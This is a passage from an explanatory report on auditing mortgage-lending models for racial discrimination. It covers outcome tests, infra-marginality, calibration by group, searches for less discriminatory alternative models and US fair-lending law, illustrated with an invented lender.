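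When such an audit finds no significant gap, that is weak evidence that none exists, because the lender may have had only 30 Black applicants. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for clinical models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and calculates the smallest gap each test could detect. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty directly. Either approach would be sensible for mortgage audits.

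An auditor can get more applications in each subgroup by combining data from several years, if the model did not change, or from several lenders that use the same vendor's model. An auditor with query access can avoid the small-sample problem with swap tests, submitting as many altered applications as the search requires.

Singh and colleagues suggest that a company checking its own model might reverse the burden of proof and require itself to show that the gap is small. This would be hard for a small lender. If it denied exactly 10 percent of both its 150 Black applicants and a much larger number of White applicants, it could rule out only gaps larger than about 4 percentage points. With the same denial rates in a subgroup with 30 Black applicants, it could rule out only gaps larger than 9 points.

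## Evidence from repayment: who defaults, and who was wrongly denied

The invented lender denied 170 low scorers because of where they wanted to buy. Subgroup analysis can find these people, but it can't show whether the lender had a good reason to turn them down. The lender might argue that borrowers in area Z default more often. Repayment records let an auditor check that claim, at least for people who got loans. They also allow a different test for discrimination, based on whether approved borrowers repaid.

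### A higher bar should mean fewer defaults

The economist Gary Becker argued that a prejudiced lender gives up profitable loans, and that this affects how its approved loans perform. Suppose a lender accepts White applicants with up to a 10 percent chance of default, but Black applicants only up to 5 percent. It will deny a Black applicant with a 7 percent chance of default while approving riskier White applicants. Among marginal borrowers, meaning those it only just approved, about 10 percent of White borrowers and 5 percent of Black borrowers will default. If marginal Black borrowers default less often than marginal White borrowers, the lender has probably set a higher bar for Black applicants.

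Becker's *Nobel Lecture* (1993) criticized the mortgage studies of the time for comparing denial rates among applicants with similar incomes and credit backgrounds. He thought researchers should instead test whether loans to Black borrowers were more profitable than loans to White borrowers. This approach doesn't require an auditor to know everything the lender considered. For example, HMDA data leave out cash reserves, but people with small reserves tend to default more, so the effect of reserves appears in the repayment record.

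Becker's version of the test considers interest rates as well as defaults. If a lender charges Black borrowers more, or is less patient when they fall behind, the extra defaults this causes can hide a higher bar for approval. Coots and colleagues therefore compared profits in their study of a personal-loan platform. A lender that prices each loan to match its risk should earn about the same return on every group, even if some groups default more. But they point out that a lender could refuse a random set of minority applicants, offer the rest fair terms, and pass this test. Comparing profits measures discrimination in pricing, so an audit of denials still has to find the marginal borrowers.

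### Why average default rates mislead

Auditors rarely know who the marginal borrowers were, so they may compare repayment among everyone who got a loan. Elzayn and colleagues found that 8.3 percent of Black borrowers and 2.3 percent of White borrowers with mortgages from 2004 to 2021 fell at least 90 days behind within two years. Galster noted in the housing journal *Cityscape* that critiques from 1993 had already discredited the argument, made by some analysts, that gaps like this are evidence that lenders do not discriminate.

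Economists call the flaw infra-marginality. A group's average default rate includes many borrowers who were far from the cutoff, and one group may have a larger share of very safe borrowers than another.

The invented lender shows how this can hide a stricter rule. Of its approved low scorers with a DTI up to 36, 10 percent defaulted. Suppose that the default rate is 2 percent for its high scorers and 16 percent for its low scorers outside Z with a DTI above 36 and up to 45.

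| Approved borrowers | Default rate | White borrowers | Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 680 or more | 2% | 760 | 475 |
| Score below 680, DTI up to 36 | 10% | 80 | 200 |
| Score below 680, DTI above 36 and up to 45 | 16% | 60 | 50 |
| **All borrowers** | | **900** | **725** |
| **Average default rate** | | **3.6%** | **5.2%** |

The averages differ because 84 percent of the White borrowers have high scores, compared with 66 percent of the Black borrowers. An auditor who compared only the averages would mistake this difference for leniency toward Black applicants.

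Comparing marginal low scorers gives the opposite result. Suppose the risk of default rises steadily from 12 percent at a DTI of 36 to 20 percent at a DTI of 45, wherever the property is. The last people approved have a DTI of 36 in Z and 45 elsewhere, so they default 12 percent of the time in Z and 20 percent elsewhere. If applicants are spread evenly around both limits, marginal Black borrowers, three quarters of whom are buying in Z, default about 14 percent of the time. Marginal White borrowers, a quarter of whom are buying there, default about 18 percent of the time. This comparison correctly shows that Black low scorers faced a higher bar on average.

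Average default rates can also suggest discrimination where there is none. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) imagine a lender that approves everyone who is at least 50 percent likely to repay. Because the groups have different mixes of risk, 71 percent of borrowers in one group repay and 64 percent in the other. These averages make it seem that the first group faced a stricter approval standard.

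Adding approval rates does not always solve the problem. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example about police searches of cars. Officers search 71 percent of the drivers in one group and find contraband in 39 percent of those searches. In the other group, they search 64 percent and find contraband in 44 percent. These numbers could arise because officers need less suspicion to search the first group, but they could also arise when officers need less suspicion to search the second, if guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in that group.

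### Combining approval and repayment rates

Gaebler and Goel nevertheless found a case in which the two rates together give a reliable answer. A group with a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate must have faced a higher bar, provided that one assumption holds. The group's share of applicants with a given chance of repaying must either rise steadily or fall steadily as that chance increases. They found that this was roughly true in data on online lending, law school admissions, bail and police stops.

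The assumption can fail when risk is easier to judge in one group than in the other. In another of their examples, a lender applies the same 50 percent cutoff to everyone, but approves 50 percent of one group and 38 percent of the other. Approved borrowers repay at rates of 62 and 67 percent, respectively, so the test wrongly finds discrimination against the second group. This matters for mortgage audits because credit files may be less informative for some racial groups.

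In US mortgage lending, the combined test is usually inconclusive. Black applicants have a lower approval rate, but Black borrowers also have a lower repayment rate, and Elzayn and colleagues found both patterns in every state. The invented lender's result is also inconclusive. It approved 72.5 percent of its Black applicants and 90 percent of its White applicants, and about 95 percent of the Black borrowers and 96 percent of the White borrowers repaid. Yet one of its rules kept 150 Black applicants from getting loans, so an inconclusive result does not rule out discrimination.

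Simoiu and colleagues proposed using differences between police departments to estimate both the threshold applied to each group and the group's risk distribution. An auditor could compare lenders instead of departments. But Gaebler and Goel warn that the estimates depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions, which the data alone cannot establish.

### The repayment nobody sees

Among the invented lender's approved low scorers with a DTI up to 36, 17 of the 170 borrowers in Z defaulted, as did 11 of the 110 elsewhere. Both rates are 10 percent, so location did not predict default in this sample. The groups are small, however, and the true rates could differ by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

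The address rule affects only people with more debt. The lender can count defaults among the 110 it approved outside Z, but the 170 it denied in Z have no repayment record. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because a lender learns the outcome only for the people it selects.

An auditor could reasonably assume that location still makes no difference above a DTI of 36, but this could be wrong. A borrower who cannot keep up with the payments can often sell the house and pay off the loan, unless the house has lost too much value. If prices in Z were falling, location might matter only for borrowers with heavy debts.

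The lender could test this by approving some of these applicants as a trial, but the trial would be slow and not very precise. Even if the lender approved all 170 and 16 percent defaulted, the estimate could be off by 5 or 6 percentage points.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, instead used credit bureau records to check whether people whose mortgage applications had failed later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among people who got a mortgage, default on other loans was highly correlated with default on the mortgage. An auditor of the invented lender could compare the later car loan and credit card payments of the 170 denied applicants with those of the 110 borrowers outside Z. But the 110 also have a new mortgage to pay, which could make them fall behind on other debts and make the denied applicants look safer than they are.

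### Applicants approved by one lender and denied by another

Elzayn and colleagues found marginal borrowers by looking for people who had sent nearly the same application to more than one lender. If one lender approved it and another denied it, the applicant was probably close to the cutoff for approval.

HMDA records do not identify applicants, so the researchers used a clustering program to group nearly identical applications. They checked the groups by counting how many loans resulted from them. Two people with an approval each would usually take out two mortgages, but one person with two approvals cannot take out two first mortgages on the same property. The researchers estimated that more than 92 percent of the groups were single individuals. The method probably misses many repeat applicants because it requires their applications to match almost exactly.

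Marginal Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than marginal White borrowers. Becker's theory predicts the opposite if lenders set a higher bar for Black applicants, so this result suggests that lenders set a slightly lower one. For applications from 2018 to 2021, marginal Black borrowers defaulted more often than marginal White borrowers in 28 of the 29 states with enough data.

*How Costly is Noise?*, by Blattner and Nelson, identifies marginal borrowers differently. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators examine whether banks serve their local communities, and banks tend to lend more just before an exam, to people they might otherwise have turned down. The paper estimates that 6.9 percent of marginal minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3 percent of other marginal borrowers. These rates are about equal, so this test also shows no sign that minority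 applicants were held to a higher standard.

Elzayn and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. Lenders or public programs may have tried to approve more minority borrowers. Lenders may also have relied on models that underestimate Black applicants' risk, or considered factors other than default, such as the loan's profitability.

Differences between lenders could also contribute to the higher default rate among Black borrowers. If one lender accepts up to a 5 percent chance of default and another up to 15 percent, anyone between those limits can be denied by the first and approved by the second. Black applicants in that range might have an average risk of 11 percent and White applicants 9 percent, even if both lenders treated everyone alike. This would be infra-marginality again, within a narrower range. Since lenders differ a good deal in strictness, the higher default rate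 is not firm evidence that they held Black applicants to a looser standard.

### How a lower bar and more wrongful denials can coexist

Elzayn and colleagues also found that, among repeat applicants who got a loan and repaid it, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than White applicants to have had every application approved. Among repeat applicants who defaulted, about 15 percent of each race had had every application approved. On this measure, Black applicants who repaid were closer to White applicants who defaulted than to White applicants who repaid.

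This and the finding about marginal borrowers can both hold because the two tests cover different people. The following hypothetical market has 1,000 repeat applicants of each race, who each apply to two lenders.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Strong file: both lenders approve, all repay | 200 | 260 |
| Borderline file: one lender approves, one denies | 800 | 740 |
| Borderline borrowers who default | 100 (12.5%) | 74 (10%) |
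| All borrowers who repay | 900 | 926 |
| Share of those who repay with two approvals | 22% | 28% |

Borderline Black borrowers default more often, as would happen if lenders held them to a slightly lower standard. But Black applicants who repay are 6 percentage points less likely to have had both applications approved, because more of them had borderline files. Most borderline borrowers repay, so a group with more borderline files will have a larger share of its creditworthy applicants denied.

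A denial of someone who later repaid was not necessarily a mistake at the time. Nine out of ten people with a 10 percent chance of default will repay, and a lender cannot know in advance which ones. The 6-point gap therefore shows that uncertainty about repayment hurts creditworthy Black applicants more, but not that lenders judged them by a different standard. The comparison also includes only people who eventually got a loan, so it omits the creditworthy applicants who were hurt most, those whom every lender denied.

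An audit should report both results. A lender could cite the default rate of its marginal borrowers to argue that it did not hold Black applicants to a higher standard, but that would not answer a complaint that it denied more Black applicants who would have repaid.

### Models that underestimate one group's risk

A risk model is calibrated if borrowers default about as often as it predicts. For example, about 10 percent of borrowers with a predicted risk of 10 percent should default. A model can be calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated for each racial group.

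Elzayn and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees to predict default from credit score, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income, state and other inputs, but not race. A model trained on 2014 loans and tested on 2017 loans underestimated default risk much more for Black borrowers than for White borrowers, especially at higher predicted risks. Credit scores alone had a similar error, so adding inputs and using trees did not remove it.

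Evidence from outside the mortgage market supports the same conclusion. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census data on race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61 percent of Black people and 47 percent of White people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years. These debts included phone and medical bills, so the figures do not measure mortgage default.

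Coots and colleagues found the error in an XGBoost model. They could not see the lending platform's own risk scores, so they trained the model on the same inputs, without race or gender. It underestimated Black borrowers' risk, which helps explain why the platform earned 7.7 percent a year on their loans and between 8.3 and 8.8 percent on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected the predictions, but would also have cut Black applicants' approval rate by about 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points. US law does not allow lenders to use a model that includes race and gender.

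If a lender denies everyone above a single risk cutoff, Becker's test is the same calculation as a calibration check at that cutoff. The auditor compares the default rates of Black and White borrowers whose predicted risk was just low enough for approval. If the Black borrowers default less, the model has overestimated their risk and in effect set a higher bar for them. Underestimating their risk has the opposite effect. The studies above suggest that underestimation is more common, but an auditor should check each lender's model.

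An auditor needs about 2,500 marginal borrowers of each race to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 10 and 12.5 percent. Few lenders have that many, so regulators who can pool records are better placed to run this check.

Calibration errors also affect the risk-adjusted regression that Jung and colleagues recommend, which compares applicants with the same estimated risk. If the estimates are too low for Black applicants, the regression compares them with White applicants who are actually safer, and part of the remaining gap in denials may reflect real risk. An auditor should check the risk estimates by race before relying on them.

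How the auditor measures race also matters. VantageScore, the company behind the credit score that Bakker and colleagues studied, reported in 2022 that the score had no such error, using an analysis that inferred race from ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced the result and found that the ZIP code method was the main reason for it. An auditor who infers race from addresses could miss the same error in a lender's model.

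A model that underestimates Black borrowers' risk can still disadvantage creditworthy Black applicants. Bakker and colleagues found that Black people had lower credit scores than White people with the same later repayment outcome. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* calls this gap "balance bias" and explains that it disadvantages the same groups that benefit from having their risk underestimated. The repeat applicants showed the same pattern.

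### Scores that are noisier for one group

A score can also be right on average for a group but poor at telling its members apart. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants have a 2 percent chance of default and the other 40 have a 20 percent chance. A lender with a cutoff of 8 percent would approve the 60 if it could identify them. If the applicants' credit histories are so short that their files all look the same, the lender can only assign everyone the average risk of 9.2 percent. It denies all 100, although about 91 would have repaid. The score still passes a calibration check because its prediction matches the group's average risk.

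Blattner and Nelson studied this problem with the credit records of 50 million people. The AUC of a widely used credit score for predicting default was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Training a separate model for each group, or giving minority applicants more weight in training, barely reduced the difference. Thin credit files, past defaults and a narrower range of accounts explained about half of it. They concluded that the main problem was the data, not the scoring method, and estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups could cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by about half.

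That estimate comes from a 2021 model of the mortgage market, and later work complicates it. Bakker and colleagues found large calibration errors by race in the general population, but they report that Blattner and Nelson did not find such errors among mortgage applicants. They agree that thin credit files group reliable minority borrowers with riskier people, but they also cite research on mortgage applications in which adding more account information would widen the gap between Black and White scores. Better data would help lenders recognize creditworthy applicants, but might also reveal risk that current scores miss.

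If applicants' credit files are too thin, retraining the lender's model on the same inputs is unlikely to help much. The auditor could instead ask the lender to collect more information, such as rent payments or bank account records, from a sample of thin-file applicants it would normally deny. The lender could then approve those who look safe on the fuller record and track whether they repay.

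## Rebuilding the model to see whether the gap shrinks

Richer credit files or other changes to a model might let a lender approve more creditworthy Black applicants. An auditor with the model and its training data can test a change by rebuilding the model, keeping it about as useful to the lender, and measuring the denial gap again. If the gap shrinks, the new version is a less discriminatory alternative. This matters in the US because a lender whose model serves a legitimate purpose may still be liable if another model would serve that purpose with less discriminatory effect (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024, *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*).

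### Taking location out of the invented tree

Suppose the auditor removes location from the invented lender's tree and gives all 700 low scorers the same DTI limit. To keep total denials at 375, the lender still has to deny 310 of them. If DTIs are spread evenly between 36 and 45, the new limit is about 39.5. Low scorers of both races have the same mix of DTIs, so the lender now denies 44 percent of each group.

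The table compares this rule with the original and with a DTI limit of 45 for everyone. It again uses the assumption that the chance of default rises from 12 percent at a DTI of 36 to 20 percent at 45, wherever the property is.

| DTI limit for low scorers | Loans | Black denial rate | White denial rate | Gap (points) | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 in Z, 45 elsewhere (original) | 1,625 | 27.5% | 10.0% | 17.5 | 70 |
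| 39.5 everywhere | 1,625 | 24.6% | 12.9% | 11.8 | 68 |
| 45 everywhere | 1,795 | 12.5% | 8.0% | 4.5 | 98 |

With a limit of 39.5, about 67 applicants in Z gain a loan and 67 elsewhere lose one, including about 30 Black applicants. The gap falls by 5.7 points and the lender expects slightly fewer defaults. With a limit of 45, nobody loses a loan and the gap falls by 13 points, but the lender makes 170 more loans and expects 27 more defaults.

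The size of the improvement depends on what the auditor holds constant. The auditor has to hold something constant, because even approving loans by lottery would leave no systematic gap.

### What it means to serve the lender as well

Gillis and colleagues hold two error rates constant, the lender's denial rate among borrowers who would repay and its approval rate among those who would default. Holding overall accuracy constant is not enough because the two errors have different costs. A lender that denies a borrower who would repay loses some interest, while one that approves a defaulter may lose much of the loan.

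The limit of 39.5 passes this test. Among the 280 low scorers with a DTI above 36 and up to 45, the expected number of good borrowers denied falls from 143 to 140, and the number of defaulters approved falls from 18 to 15. The limit of 45 fails because it raises the number of defaulters approved from 18 to 45, though it denies no good borrowers in this group.

Requiring both error rates to hold would rule out an alternative that is fairer and more profitable for this lender. Gillis and colleagues show that a lender maximizes profit by approving anyone whose chance of repaying is at least L/(L + R), where L is the loss on a default and R is the profit on a good loan. The invented lender already approves people outside Z with a 20 percent chance of default, so it acts as if one default wipes out the profit from four good loans. By that standard the 170 extra loans are worth making, because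 143 would be repaid and 27 would default, leaving a profit equal to about 34 good loans.

All of this assumes that location does not predict default. If low scorers in Z defaulted 4 percentage points more often than others with the same DTI, neither new rule would be more profitable than the original. The lender cannot rule out a difference of that size from its records, because it has never made these loans in Z.

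### A random forest in place of a logistic model

An auditor can also keep the inputs and change the type of model. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied how this would affect different racial groups. Using 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013, they compared how well a logistic regression and a random forest predicted whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. Neither model had race as an input. In results they presented in September 2020, the AUC on new loans was 0.857 for the logistic regression and 0.863 for the random forest.

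A more flexible model lowers predicted risk for some borrowers and raises it for others, even if the average prediction stays the same. If a logistic model gives ten borrowers a 5 percent risk each, a forest might give five of them 2 percent and the other five 8 percent. Fewer Black and Hispanic borrowers were among those whose predicted risk fell.

A random forest may produce a larger gap between racial groups than an older logistic model for two reasons. It may fit the true relationship between finances and default more closely, which hurts groups with more people in the ranges where the older model underestimated risk. Or it may combine inputs in a way that reveals race, and so charge borrowers based on their group's average default rate. Fuster and colleagues added race to the models to tell these explanations apart. If the forest's gain in accuracy came mostly from inferring race, a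 logistic model given race should have nearly matched it.

Adding race to the logistic model, alone and combined with other inputs, closed only about 8 percent of the difference in AUC between it and the forest. When the switch to the forest came first and race was added second, race supplied about 10 percent of the total improvement. The order mattered more for precision, the share of predicted defaults that really happened. Race's part was 31 percent in the first order and 6 percent in the second. The forest's flexibility seems to explain most of the gain, but its inputs still carried a good deal of information about race. The forest could tell Black and Hispanic borrowers from others with an AUC of 0.753, about the same as the logistic model's 0.749.

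They then simulated a competitive market in which lenders set each applicant's interest rate by predicted risk and refused anyone they could not lend to profitably.

| Simulated outcome | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers accepted | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| White borrowers accepted | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Acceptance gap (points) | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| Black borrowers' average rate, relative to the market | +0.02 points | +0.06 points |
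| White borrowers' average rate, relative to the market | −0.08 points | −0.09 points |

The forest narrowed the gap in acceptance and widened the gap in interest rates. The acceptance gap probably narrowed because the forest could separate safer applicants from the risky ones the logistic model had grouped them with. An auditor who looked only at denials would count the forest as an improvement and miss the wider gap in interest rates.

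The data contained only loans that lenders made in years of fairly tight credit, so the simulation provides little evidence about people they turned away.

### Different results when the target is a past decision

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in newer records. The paper comes mostly from staff of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights organization. It used 2021 HMDA data to compare five kinds of model, including a single decision tree and a random forest, for a simulated lender with $1 billion to lend. Without race or other demographic inputs, the random forest was the most accurate model, with a median accuracy above 67 percent, and it also denied a larger share of Black applicants than the others did. But some comparisons of error rates suggested that the forest disadvantaged White applicants,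 so the choice of measure could have reversed the conclusion.

HMDA data do not include repayment, so Samad and colleagues assumed that every denied applicant would have defaulted and every approved one would have repaid. Under that assumption, a model is accurate if it reproduces the lenders' decisions, including any unfair ones. This may partly explain why the forest did worse by Black applicants in their study than in the simulation by Fuster and colleagues, which used real defaults.

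The assumption can make a good repair look less accurate than it is. Judged against the invented lender's past decisions, the single limit of 39.5 is wrong about 134 of the 2,000 applicants, which lowers accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, but it predicts repayment slightly better than the original. An auditor who has only past decisions should be wary of any estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer.

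### How to search

The simplest search is to drop one input at a time. The auditor retrains the model without that input, resets the cutoff so that the lender denies the same number of people, and records the new gap and accuracy. An input deserves a closer look if removing it shrinks the gap a lot and lowers accuracy only a little.

This works well for the invented tree because no other input in it carries information about location. In a real ensemble, property value, loan size and county could supply much of the information lost by removing tract, as happened when Tenev trained XGBoost without ethnicity. The gap would then barely change, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that tract doesn't contribute to it. Dropping related inputs together partly solves this. Gillis and colleagues doubt that checking inputs can find or rule out a less discriminatory alternative when a model is complex.

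The auditor can also vary the training program's settings. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* gives a realistic starting point for boosted trees on New York mortgage applications: 256 trees, each at most five levels deep, with a learning rate of 0.18 and half of the inputs available at a time. Five depths, four learning rates and three sets of inputs would give 60 models to compare. Varying depth is useful because it affects which inputs can work in combination. In a boosted model with one split per tree, having a property in Z would add the same amount to an applicant's predicted risk score whatever their credit score or debt. This could still produce a stricter debt limit in Z, because it would leave less room for debt below the cutoff. Deeper trees could add the penalty only for applicants with low credit scores and high debt.

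Retraining with the same settings but a new random draw of loans can also change the gap. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues tested logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on three datasets, including New York's 2017 HMDA file. They trained 5,000 models of each kind on each of 45 samples. The highest and lowest approval disparities often differed by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. The main exception was random forests on the HMDA data, where choosing the model with the smallest disparity could reduce accuracy by about 5 percent.

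Those figures probably overstate what a mortgage lender would find. Each sample had only 3,000 records, and models trained on hundreds of thousands would differ less from one another. The models again predicted whether a lender had made the loan, and the comparison was between White applicants and everyone else.

Penalized training, one of the repairs that Tenev tried on boosted trees, minimizes

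prediction error + λ × (difference between the groups' scores),

where λ sets the weight on the second term. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and as λ grows the two groups' scores move closer together. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, an online lending company's account of its own practice, describes a related method. In adversarial training, a second model tries to recover the applicant's group and the first model learns to prevent it.

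After any of these searches, the auditor can plot each model as a point, with accuracy on one axis and the gap on the other. Most models will be worse than some other model on both measures. The rest form a frontier, along which a smaller gap always means lower accuracy. If the lender's current model is well inside the frontier, the lender could have reduced the gap without losing accuracy. If the model is on the frontier, the question is how much accuracy the lender should give up to reduce the gap.

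### When to stop searching

A lender can always train one more model, and critics of these searches object that they have no natural end. Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule. After t models, they bound the chance that the next one will beat the best so far:

p = 1 − [(t − 1)/α + 1]^(−1/(t − 1)),

where α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. A better model cannot reduce the gap below zero, so the expected improvement from one more model is at most p times the current gap. For a gap of 11.8 points, the limit is about 1.3 points after 60 models and 0.12 points after 1,000. The lender stops when the limit falls below the improvement that would justify the cost of another model.

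In their experiments, the gains became tiny much sooner, with each model after about the 60th improving the result by only hundredths of a percent. The computing time for all of their final models, about four million, cost roughly $165. A lender with more data would pay more for each model, but training 60 of them hardly seems a burden.

The rule covers only repeated runs of the same training procedure. If the hypothetical lender kept retraining with location as an input, and splitting on Z improved the fit to its data, every run might find that split again. The lender could then show that further retraining was pointless without having tried removing location.

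Gillis and colleagues can sometimes prove that no alternative exists among linear models. Their method minimizes disparity under hard limits on both error rates. It found a provably optimal answer within one hour in 14 of 18 tests. In one test on credit data, the difference in wrongful denials between people with thin credit files and others fell from 13.9 to 3.3 points, and both overall error rates improved slightly. None of the three datasets contained mortgages. The method does not extend to tree ensembles, but it can still show that a simple model would perform as well as a forest with less disparity.

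### The study by NFHA and FairPlay

Penalized training provides the most-cited kind of evidence that models can be made fairer without losing accuracy. *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching* (Merrill, Jones and colleagues, April 2024) applied it to 3.2 million US mortgages from 2010 to 2016. The models were neural networks, not trees, and predicted whether a borrower would fall 60 days behind within four years. The penalty measured how far apart the groups' scores were.

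Nationally, the best ordinary network had an approval ratio of 0.75 for Black applicants and the best penalized one had 0.85, both with an AUC of 0.80. In Los Angeles the ratio rose from 0.65 to 0.75, with an AUC of 0.85 for both.

The organizations involved had an interest in this result. FairPlay, the company whose staff built the models, offers to make lenders' models fairer. NFHA, which supplied the data and reviewed the work, campaigns against housing discrimination. The Wells Fargo Foundation, the charitable arm of a large mortgage lender, funded the work. Merrill and colleagues disclose the funding and call their findings preliminary.

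The result is also uncertain because Merrill and colleagues rounded every AUC and approval ratio to the nearest 0.05 when they chose the best models. A fairer model could therefore have the same rounded AUC of 0.80 after losing almost 0.05, several times the 0.006 that Fuster and colleagues gained by switching to a forest. Merrill and colleagues write that many fairer models matched the ordinary ones to the second decimal, which suggests that the real loss was small, but the rounded figures do not show how much of the 0.10 gain remains at that level of accuracy.

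The data also contained no denied applicants, so the study treated the riskiest sixth of actual borrowers as if the lender had denied them. Real denied applicants may look quite different. About one in 12 HMDA records appeared more than once because the matching process linked each of them to several loans. The study is good evidence that the method deserves a trial on a lender's full application file, but weaker evidence that the lender would see a gain of the same size.

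### Gains that vanish on new data

Merrill and colleagues tried 100 settings for each type of model and picked the best ones using the same later loans on which they reported results. This makes the chosen models look better than they are. If 100 models all had a true gap of 15 points, and chance independently moved each measured gap by about 1 point, the lowest measured gap would be about 12.5 points. That apparent improvement would disappear with the next batch of applicants.

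Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested whether reductions in disparity from retraining hold up on new data. They repeatedly drew 100 retrained models, chose the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data, and checked it on another. On a large dataset used to predict income, disparity in the second set fell by 4.5 points for single decision trees and by about 1 point for random forests, and the forests became slightly more useful. On 1,000 German loans, no reduction was statistically significant. Gillis and colleagues had more success with simpler linear models, whose reductions held up on new data in 15 of 18 tests.

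As with subgroup searches, the auditor needs fresh data to fix this. Here that means splitting the file into three parts: one to train the models, one to choose among them and one to report the result.

A plaintiff who searches after the fact has an even greater advantage. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves every past applicant who repaid, no past applicant who defaulted, and everyone who applied after the model went into use. It has perfect accuracy on the past applicants and no disparity on the later ones, but no lender could use it. They conclude that a court cannot identify a less discriminatory alternative from measured performance alone, and must also ask whether the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well on future applicants. That is harder to show for a complicated model than for a simple one.

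The same uncertainty makes a lender's discarded models poor evidence of bad intent, though they do show how wide the search was. On the income data, Laufer and colleagues chose one random forest from each set of 100, and their choice had the smallest disparity on new data only 30 to 37 percent of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer.

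### How much accuracy a lender should give up

Regulators have not settled how effective a less discriminatory alternative must be or how much extra cost a lender must accept. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) declined to require that an alternative be "equally effective", while the Federal Housing Finance Agency suggested that it need only be comparable and might carry some minimal cost. Procedures for credit examiners have worded the standard in several ways. Hays and colleagues note that HUD said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some added cost would not rule out an alternative.

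Some lenders have set their own limit on how much performance they will give up. A few of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest one within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance. How strict this is depends on the measure. For AUC, 1 percent of the forest's 0.863 is about 0.009, more than the whole gain from replacing the logistic model. A lender could use that tolerance to justify going back to its old model, or a regulator could use it to ask why the lender had adopted the new one.

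Stating the effect of a rebuilt model in loans and defaults would be more informative than giving the change in AUC. For the invented lender, a limit of 45 everywhere means 170 more loans, 27 more defaults and a gap 13 points smaller, which the lender or a court can weigh. A change in AUC reflects the whole range of risk, including applicants who would get the same decision from every version of the model.

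### Whether using race in the search is itself discrimination

Every search needs race data, at least to measure the gap. The objection is that a lender that picks a model because of its effect on racial groups is making a decision based on race, which the ban on disparate treatment forbids.

The strength of this evidence depends on where race enters the process. Samad and colleagues found that adding race as an input generally lowered the denial rate for Black applicants, and for the random forest it reduced one of the worst results. But the lender would then treat two otherwise identical files differently because of race, which is the clearest case of disparate treatment. Penalized training uses race only while the model is learning. Laufer and colleagues retrained the model and chose among the results, using race only to compare finished models, and they note that the model this produces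 does not explicitly use the protected attribute. With either of these last two methods, changing an applicant's recorded race would never change the decision.

The last method seems the easiest to defend, because the lender would have considered each candidate anyway and uses race only to see which one does less harm. If the lender could not use race to measure the gap, it also could not tell whether its model had one. Penalized training is less clearly defensible, since the program may learn to favor inputs because they identify a group.

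The invented lender could do this by reversing its location rule, with a DTI limit of 45 in Z and 36 elsewhere. It would then deny 17.5 percent of Black applicants and 14 percent of White applicants. The gap of 3.5 points is smaller than the 4.5 points from a limit of 45 everywhere, but the lender would deny 110 low scorers outside Z because of their address, 50 of them Black. A search based only on the smallest gap would select this rule.

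Something milder may have happened in the national model of Merrill and colleagues. They estimated how much each input contributed to the ordinary and the penalized neural networks. The credit score's share was 59 percent in the ordinary network and 52 percent in the penalized one, and the loan-to-value ratio's share fell from 20 to 13 percent. The share for loans that came through the wholesale channel rose from 1 to 6 percent, and the share for the number of housing units in the property rose from under 1 to 4 percent. These two inputs may predict default in ways the ordinary network missed, or they may mostly separate racial groups. An auditor could find out by running the input accountability test on them, as for an input that widens the gap.

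## What the law counts as discrimination

Whether the invented lender broke the law depends on why it had a stricter limit in area Z and on which statute applies. The two federal laws on mortgage lending, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), both forbid disparate treatment. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also forbids unjustified disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulations under ECOA, declared that ECOA does not forbid disparate impact. Some states go further than either federal law.

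### The Fair Housing Act and the causal link

The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race. A separate section covers mortgages. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a nonprofit objected that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing to projects in mostly Black city neighborhoods and too few to projects in White suburbs. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that a plaintiff could bring a discrimination claim under the Act without proving intent, partly because "otherwise make unavailable" refers to the result of an action and not its motive.

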